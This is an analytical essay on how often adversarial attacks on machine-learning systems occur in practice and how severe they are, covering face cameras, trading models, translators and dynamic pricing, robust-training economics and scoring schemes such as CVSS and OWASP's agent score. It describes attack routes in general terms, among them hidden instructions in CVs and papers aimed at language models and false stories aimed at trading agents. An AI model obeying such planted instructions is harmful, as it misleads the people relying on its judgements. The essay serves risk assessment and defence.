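In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs outside the laboratory. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The hundred adversarial phishing pages that a commercial detector had flagged as uncertain also come from their study. The detector flagged 9,174 pages this way in one month. Some of the tricks on the hundred pages, such as blurring a logo, are decades old. The researchers couldn't rule out that attackers had used optimisation, because they couldn't tell from a finished page how its maker had designed it. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered,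 "We cannot prove it (yet)".

An attacker can also learn less from a deployed system than from a laboratory model. Facebook's spam defence checks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and last for the content of a post. The first check blocks the rapid queries that a black-box search needs. Blocked spammers typically don't find out which check stopped them, so they don't know what to change.

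Attackers can use skill in place of computation. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure an attack's effort in queries, and by that measure the winning attack took the least. But the two winners finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-place contestant, working alone, finished on day 12. The winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their work. Of 88 research papers on attacks and defences, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that counted people's time.

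### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't pay for a robust model, one trained to resist adversarial inputs, given what it costs in computation and accuracy. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost through robust training and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An error on an honest input costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

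$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

The left side is the loss that the robust model prevents by resisting attacks, and the right side is the loss from its extra errors on honest inputs. If both kinds of error cause the same loss, the equation reduces to $z=pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of its inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

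Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are a strong assumption. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss in the same example rises to about 48 points. The recommendation therefore depends on the rate of attacks and their relative cost, which few companies know.

The equation still helps explain why a trading firm might refuse robust training. In the experiment by Nehemya and colleagues, robust training reduced accuracy from almost 70% to just under 60%. If an error caused by an attack costs the firm as much as any other error, about one in seven predictions would have to be attacked before the retraining saved money, even if it had removed the attack's effect entirely.

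Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. They objected that some attacks had an easier alternative, some wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wanted, and others had come only from researchers. In several cases, ordinary security measures would have been enough to stop the attack. A hat with a printed patch, for example, would draw attention to someone trying to avoid recognition.

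Only one of the eight cases was a crime that relied on deceiving a model. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or in-person registration, because even a more accurate face model would be weak proof of identity. They consider robust training hard to avoid for the antivirus program Cylance, because anyone could buy the program and take it apart.

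They are too dismissive of attacks that copy a commercial translator. They see little reason for such an attack because a competitor would have to copy more than 5,000 language pairs. But Wallace and colleagues used their copies to find sentences that fooled the original services, which required copying only one language pair.

The review also left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. This makes sense in a review of optimised attacks, but it excludes the methods that known attackers mostly use. Its classification doesn't include prompt injection either.

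Raff and colleagues still say banks, governments and companies that supply models to others should prepare for optimised attacks. They expect these attacks to become the easiest option eventually, as companies close the simpler gaps in their security.

### The case for taking the attacks seriously

An attack can exploit a model without optimisation. A blurred logo works because the detector recognises it less well than a person does. A customer who gives away a password loses just as much as if a program had chosen the blur. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. By that definition, attackers use adversarial examples all the time. If the term covers only optimised inputs, there may be no confirmed case outside research.

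Both sides therefore cite the same evidence. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the hundred phishing pages as a sign that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. It also states that more than 9,000 phishing sites evaded the detector, although Apruzzese and colleagues report only that the detector was uncertain about them and passed them to analysts.

Optimised attacks have also become easier to make because attackers can develop them on a free public model or a cheap copy of a commercial one, as the attacks on image models and translators showed. Attackers don't strictly need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes and keep the best one at each step. This would presumably take more attempts than following a gradient, but require less knowledge of the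 model.

Language models could make attacks easier in another way. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that optimisation takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern in common. Language models can write both the code for such a tool and many variations of a text. They also create new targets that anyone can attack with ordinary sentences. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't show that more have happened.

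### What can incident reports show?

The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of the growth since 2022 may be unrelated to adversarial inputs, because the database covers every kind of alleged harm from AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) still finds relatively few documented attacks on AI agents despite extensive research, but recommends preparing for them because the harm could be great.

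Other recent papers repeat the sceptical view without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns programs that detect network intrusions, says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a search of its own. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of research on robustness has yet to show much practical impact, though it acknowledges that the risk may change as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems.

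A large incident database may contain few attacks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 "incidents" involving language models. Of the 6,639 it could classify, 6,297 come from public lists of software vulnerabilities, which describe flaws that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so. The other 342 come from a database of harms and controversies.

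The lack of reports is still some evidence. Suppose that 100 optimised attacks have taken place, and that each had a 1% chance of somebody recognising and reporting it. The chance of no report at all would be

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,$$

or 37%. With 1,000 attacks, it would be about 0.004%. An empty record would therefore be compatible with occasional attacks but not with routine ones, unless the chance of discovery is far below 1%. It could be, because the victim has to notice the error and then work out how the attacker produced the input.

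Government taxonomies mainly classify what is possible, so they don't establish which attacks a real attacker would use. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from two Japanese government bodies, describes eleven major types of attack and the damage each can do. The American taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes real cases, but the ones against ID.me involved masks and wigs.

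Surveys mostly measure how worried people are about attacks. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, participants worried mainly about poisoning, and according to Raff and colleagues only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners are most concerned about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks studies evasion. It also says that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, so their lack of concern isn't a reliable guide to the risk.

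Forecasts can also overestimate these attacks. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The eight search results that Apruzzese and colleagues found that year don't suggest that such attacks were nearly that common.

### Five tests for each application

An attacker has to have access to the model's input, know enough about the model, have the resources for the attack and avoid getting caught. Even then, the attack makes sense only if no easier method would work.

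Anyone can walk past a camera, but an outsider normally can't query the face detector behind it, and a printed pattern designed to fool one model often fails against another. Printing a pattern is cheap, but a failed attempt may leave the attacker on film. Wearing a mask or taking a different street is usually easier.

**Market data.** Anyone with a trading account can add orders to the order book. But they can't see the victim's forecasts, so they can't easily tell whether an optimised sequence of orders worked. Other traders may fill the orders, and the exchange can trace who placed them. Ordinary spoofing needs no substitute model, so optimisation is worthwhile only if it makes the orders cheaper or harder to prosecute. An attacker who can alter a firm's data feed has already broken in and may have more profitable options.

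An attacker can plant a false news story with only a public account and a believable event, without knowing anything about the model. Profiting from the story requires a trade that investigators can trace, but a saboteur doesn't need to trade. Hidden characters add little for an attacker who is willing to publish an outright lie.

**Translation and text analysis.** Public translators answer queries from anyone, so an attacker can easily test many versions of a sentence. The risk of punishment is higher for a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV, which carries their name, than for an anonymous poster, who can open another account. Attackers can often succeed by misspelling words by hand or writing a plain instruction. Optimisation is more useful to someone who needs one particular error, such as a different account number in a translated payment request.

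A shop that uses dynamic pricing asks customers for data and then shows them the resulting price, so a buyer can change one detail and see the effect immediately, without needing a gradient. Lying to an insurer or lender is riskier because it may be fraud. To alter a rival's market report, a company would need access to the rival's systems or data supplier, but it can legally influence the rival's price by changing its own.

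The table gives the strongest evidence for each route. "Documented" means people have used the route for their own ends. "Deployed" means researchers made it work at least sometimes on a commercial product or service, and "laboratory" includes simulations. "Proposed" routes are untested.

| Application | Route | Optimised input? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Covering the face, masks or wigs | No | Documented |
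| Cameras | Photograph held up in randomly coloured light | No | Deployed |
| Cameras | Printed face patch or thermal clothing | Yes | Laboratory |
| Cameras | Backdoor that hides a face | No | Proposed |
| Stock prediction | Spoofing | No | Documented |
| Stock prediction | Calculated orders or altered price feed | Yes | Laboratory |
| Stock prediction | False press release or hijacked news account | No | Documented |
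| Stock prediction | Look-alike letters or hidden clauses in headlines | No | Laboratory |
| Stock prediction | False story aimed at a language-model agent | No | Laboratory |
| Text | Hidden instructions in CVs and research papers | No | Documented |
| Text | Invisible characters in phishing links | No | Documented |
| Text | Altered sentences sent to a translator | Yes | Deployed |
| Text | Altered photographs that a model describes | Yes | Deployed |
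| Text | False translations planted in training data | No | Laboratory |
| Text | Hidden instruction to mistranslate a contract | No | Proposed |
| Pricing | False information given to an insurer | No | Documented |
| Pricing | Drivers logging off together | No | Documented |
| Pricing | Misleading comment in a rival agent's market report | No | Laboratory |
| Pricing | Holding seats or faking refusals to move a price | No | Proposed |

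Spoofing and false press releases deceive human traders as well as models, so the victim of a documented attack isn't always a model. Hidden instructions in research papers are a clearer case of an attack on a model, because they have no purpose unless a language model reads them. *When AI reviews science* (2026) cites such incidents as a reason to leave important or disputed judgements to people.

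None of the documented routes uses an optimised input. The optimised attacks that have worked on commercial services all involve text or pictures that anyone can submit, and the attacker loses almost nothing if an attempt fails. The first confirmed criminal use of an optimised input is therefore more likely to involve a translator, a content filter or a chatbot than a surveillance camera or a trading firm's private model.

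## How does severity differ between the four?

An attack success rate counts a model's errors, but errors of the same kind can have very different consequences. Suppose 1,000 people wearing a pattern that hides their faces walk past a police camera, and one of them is on the watchlist. A study would count 1,000 successes, but the police would have missed one wanted person, and an officer might still recognise him further down the street.

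A successful attack can even benefit its victim, as when a campaign of false good news left the owner of a simulated trading agent $1,309 better off. Radanliev and colleagues reviewed 78 studies and recorded success rate, size of perturbation, extra computation and transfer to other models, none of which measures how much a victim lost.

### Typical cases and credible worst cases

A typical successful attack on a face detection camera lets someone on a shop's watchlist walk in unnoticed. They may steal something or just shop normally. Operators already have to allow for this, because the software misses some people even without an attack. In the worst credible case, an intruder gets past an unattended perimeter, or a violent suspect gets past the police, and then kills someone. That death counts towards the attack's severity only if an alert would have led somebody to prevent it.

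A deceived trading agent typically makes one bad trade, which might cost its owner several hundred dollars. In the worst case, the market falls. In the simulated crash with 400 agents, each owner had holdings worth $30,000 and the average loss was 5.2%, which is about $1,560 per owner and $624,000 in total.

A fall across a real market could cost far more, but headline figures overstate the loss. The $2.2 billion fall in Emulex's value counts every share in the company, including those whose owners didn't sell and recovered most of the money the same day. If a million shares had sold for $20 below their real value, the sellers would have lost $20 million and the buyers would have gained that amount.

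When a shop misreads a message, the result is usually a complaint filed as praise or a late refund, but a misreading in a police inquiry can lead to someone being detained. The man arrested over a mistranslated "good morning" was released within hours, and the error was accidental. A credible worst case is a deliberate mistranslation that no one checks for weeks, or a call to violence that gets past a platform's filter because it contains hidden characters.

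An underpriced sale costs the seller a few dollars. At worst, a program sells a warehouse full of goods below cost before anyone notices, or false data distorts a whole market. Rival pricing agents might keep lowering their prices in response to one another, as they did in Lee and Park's simulation, until a company closes, and its customers might then pay more for years.

### Six dimensions of severity

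The entries in this table are judgements based on the cases and experiments above, not measurements.

| | Cameras | Stock prediction | Translation and text analysis | Dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Often nothing; at worst, lives | Often hundreds of dollars; at worst, many millions | Often a delay; at worst, liberty or life | A few dollars a sale; at worst, a business |
| Who bears it | The people the camera protects | The agent's owner and others who trade at the false price | Often someone who never chose to use the system | The seller, and sometimes other customers |
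| Speed | The miss is instant, but harm may follow much later | Seconds to minutes | As fast as someone acts on the text | Minutes in a price war, months for repeated small lies |
| Reversibility | Goods can be replaced, but injuries may be permanent | Prices often recover, but most trades stand | A refund can be corrected, an arrest only partly | Mostly reversible, unless a company closes |
| Ease of detection | Hard, because a miss raises no alert | The price move is obvious, its cause less so | Hard for anyone who can't read the original | Hard, because the sale looks ordinary |
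| Spread to others | Little, unless sites share a detector | Fast, through the price | Wide, if many people use one service | Through rivals' pricing programs |

Investors can be left with losses even after the market recovers. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from the price just before the crash, so someone who had sold at 9% below the pre-crash price still took the loss.

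Small losses add up when detection is slow. If buyers misreport their data 100 times a day and each instance costs the seller $5, the seller loses $3,500 if it notices after a week and $182,500 if it notices after a year.

How far the harm from an attack spreads depends partly on how many companies use the same model. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter describes a trade-off. If each company builds its own model, an attack on one may not work on the others, but the companies can't pool their spending on defence. A shared model may be better protected, but a successful attack on it threatens every application that uses it. Comiter therefore recommends that operators keep maps of which systems share data or models. Public translators and off-the-shelf detectors carry more of this risk than a trading firm's private model.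 In a market, though, one firm's error can also affect others by moving prices, whichever models they use.

### Many small losses or one large one

An invented comparison shows why there is no single ranking. Suppose that buyers manipulate a shop's prices 10,000 times a year at a cost of $5 each, so the shop loses $50,000. A trading firm faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a manipulation that would cost $100 million. Its expected loss is

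$$0.001 \times \$100{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000.$$

The pricing attacks happen much more often, but the trading attack has twice the expected loss and a more severe worst case. The shop can budget for its loss as a running cost. The trading firm loses nothing in most years, so it can easily neglect the risk.

The expected loss also depends on the yearly probability of a disaster, which is very hard to measure. At 1 in 2,000 the two losses are equal, and at 1 in 10,000 the pricing attacks cost five times as much. Twenty years without a disaster would hardly help to narrow the probability down, since the chance of that happening is 98% at 1 in 1,000 and 99.8% at 1 in 10,000.

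The ranking can also change depending on whose losses are counted. If the trading firm has only $50 million of its own money, its lenders and customers bear the rest of the loss. The firm's own expected loss is then $50,000, the same as the shop's, so it has less reason to prevent the attack than a regulator would want.

### What security scores measure

Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score mixes likelihood with consequence, because it combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality (whether secrets leak), integrity (whether data or results become wrong) and availability (whether the system keeps working). *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risk, cites a critique that CVSS is a proxy for an organisation's risk and not a proper index of severity.

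Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, tried to use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score the general weakness that lets attackers force errors in classifiers trained with gradients. CVSS scores are meant to reflect the "reasonable worst case", but an algorithm has too many uses to say which worst case is reasonable. When the researchers considered a car that might crash because its autopilot relies on the algorithm, the score was 10.0, the maximum. They call this probably unreasonable and suspect that the problem is with CVSS.

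One T-shirt design hides its wearer from two publicly available person detectors. The same detector might count shoppers in one building and monitor the entrance for intruders in another, so a severity score for the detector alone can't show how severe a miss would be.

Even when the use is known, the CVSS base score doesn't account for how much money could be lost. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet falsify a program's data, with no other effect, scores 7.5 if the assessor rates the damage to integrity as high. The score is the same whether the data is the price of a T-shirt or of a share. Version 4.0 lets assessors record whether a system can recover, but this doesn't change the score.

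Several projects have tried to adapt such scores to AI. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) proposes a score based on how security experts rank the features of an attack. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) also calls for ratings designed for AI, but its sample entry rates "Inadequate Input Filtering" as "High to Critical" regardless of how the system is used. That category could cover both a misfiled complaint and false evidence against a suspect.

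Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks on language models with four existing systems, including CVSS and SSVC, a scheme for deciding how urgently to act. The ratings varied little, which they take as a sign that the systems are poorly suited to these attacks. Their method may partly explain the result, because they had three language models do the rating and averaged the results for each factor, which tends to pull ratings towards the middle. They reviewed the models' reasoning and tested the method on nine software flaws that already had official ratings. The models reproduced the CVSS entries exactly for seven of the flaws, but the SSVC entries for only one.

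OWASP, the web-security non-profit that also lists denial of inventory as a threat, published a draft score for AI agents in 2026. It starts from the CVSS base score, $C$, and calculates

$$\text{score}=\Big[C+(10-C)\,\frac{F}{10}\,T\Big]M.$$

$F$ is the sum of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features of the agent such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 otherwise. $M$ ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

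In one of its examples, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. CVSS scores this only 6.9, or "Medium". With $F=7.5$, $T=0.97$ and $M=1$, the formula raises the score to about 9.2, or "Critical". The higher score is more sensible, but the increase depends on what the agent can do, not on how many people lose water. An agent controlling a garden fountain could get the same score. Likewise, a trading agent with $20,000 to spend could score the same as one with $20 million.

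The formula also gives different cases similar scores. With the same values of $F$, $T$ and $M$, base scores of 4 and 9 become 8.4 and 9.7. OWASP warns that differences between scores don't correspond to differences in financial loss, and advises users to compare only the broad bands.

OWASP and Spring et al. both see promise in SSVC, in which each party follows its own decision tree. This lets a software supplier and a company that uses the software reach different conclusions. But people harmed by the software, such as the man arrested over a mistranslation, may not belong to either group.

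### What policy categories leave out

Comiter names five areas that need attention first: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that AI is taking over, and civil society. He doesn't name trading or pricing. He would make security rules compulsory for government systems and for private ones where an attack could seriously harm society or public safety, and optional for lower-risk uses. A retail trading agent might look low-risk on its own, but hundreds of them together could move a price.

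He also proposes that operators ask five questions before adopting AI: what value it adds, how easy it is to attack, what damage an attack would do, what they would lose by not using it, and what alternatives exist. His question about damage includes the likelihood of an attack, which overlaps with the question about ease. A difficult but disastrous attack could therefore count as less serious under both questions.

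In his example, an attack on a social network's extremist-content filter at worst makes it useless, which is no worse than having no filter. This comparison is helpful but doesn't work for every system. If a camera has replaced a guard, an attack can leave the building less safe than it was before the camera. An attack can also make a pricing program sell an item for a penny, which wouldn't happen with a fixed price tag. Even an attack on a filter can leave people worse off if the network has relied on the filter to replace moderators.

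The EU AI Act mainly sorts systems by use. It bans some uses, imposes strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure of AI in some others, and leaves most of the rest alone. Developers of high-risk systems will have to guard against adversarial inputs and poisoned data.

The Act's risk classes cover the four applications unevenly. The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims or suspects in serious crimes. Most other systems that identify people at a distance are high-risk. A detector that only finds faces or bodies doesn't identify anyone, so it normally falls outside these categories, even if it is a building's only security.

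The Act's high-risk list includes programs that screen job applications, assess people's credit or price life and health insurance. It doesn't include stock trading, car insurance or ordinary shop prices. The Act's introduction lists translating initial documents as preparatory work that need not count as high-risk, although a mistranslated post has led to an arrest.

These gaps exist because the list is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while other laws govern financial markets. Before adding a use to the list, the European Commission must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily it could be reversed. But the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a system's class doesn't measure severity alone.

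### Whose loss counts?

All these ratings treat a successful attack as bad, which is not always right. Comiter compares a kidnapper who wears patterned glasses to hide from police cameras with a Uyghur in China who wears the same glasses to avoid persecution. Publishing a defence against the glasses would help catch the kidnapper but could also help the Chinese state. Comiter considers this a dilemma and thinks human-rights groups should teach people how such attacks can protect them.

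His example relies too much on the glasses, which he says always work. Physical patterns are rarely that reliable. Someone who depends on one for safety is harmed most when it fails, because the police may then detain them.

The same question arises in democracies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A passer-by who had used a pattern to hide from those cameras would have avoided unlawful surveillance. But few passers-by can judge whether a deployment is lawful, and the same pattern would also have hidden a dangerous suspect, whose next victim would be harmed whether or not the surveillance was lawful.

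In dynamic pricing, much of the seller's loss can be the buyer's gain. In the earlier example of a $5 price cut, the buyer gained half of what the seller lost. Someone who counts only the seller's loss will therefore consider the attack twice as severe as someone who subtracts the buyer's gain.

The case for self-defence is strongest when the data shows only how much a customer is willing to pay. A shopper who hides what phone they use costs the shop no more to serve, and may never have agreed to let the shop use that information. Annual mileage is different because it helps predict what a driver will cost the insurer. A driver who understates it leaves others to cover part of that cost, and the lie may be fraud. Hiding the phone can still do some harm, since a shop that loses money this way may raise its prices for everyone.

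### Where the ranking changes

Stock prediction has the largest credible worst-case financial loss, while dynamic pricing probably has the most frequent losses. Face detection and translation are the most serious if irreversible harm to people matters more than money. Ranking all four requires value judgments as well as measurement, such as whether a wrongful detention is worse than $624,000 lost by 400 investors, and whether hiding from an unlawful camera should count as a loss at all.

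Other parts of the ranking depend on missing data. The expected loss from a market event depends on how many shares trading agents hold and how many of those agents would react to the same false report. For cameras, the missing figure is how many people who evaded detection went on to harm someone. For text, it is how often a person or program acts on a manipulated translation. For pricing, the total loss depends on how many sellers use data that customers can falsify.
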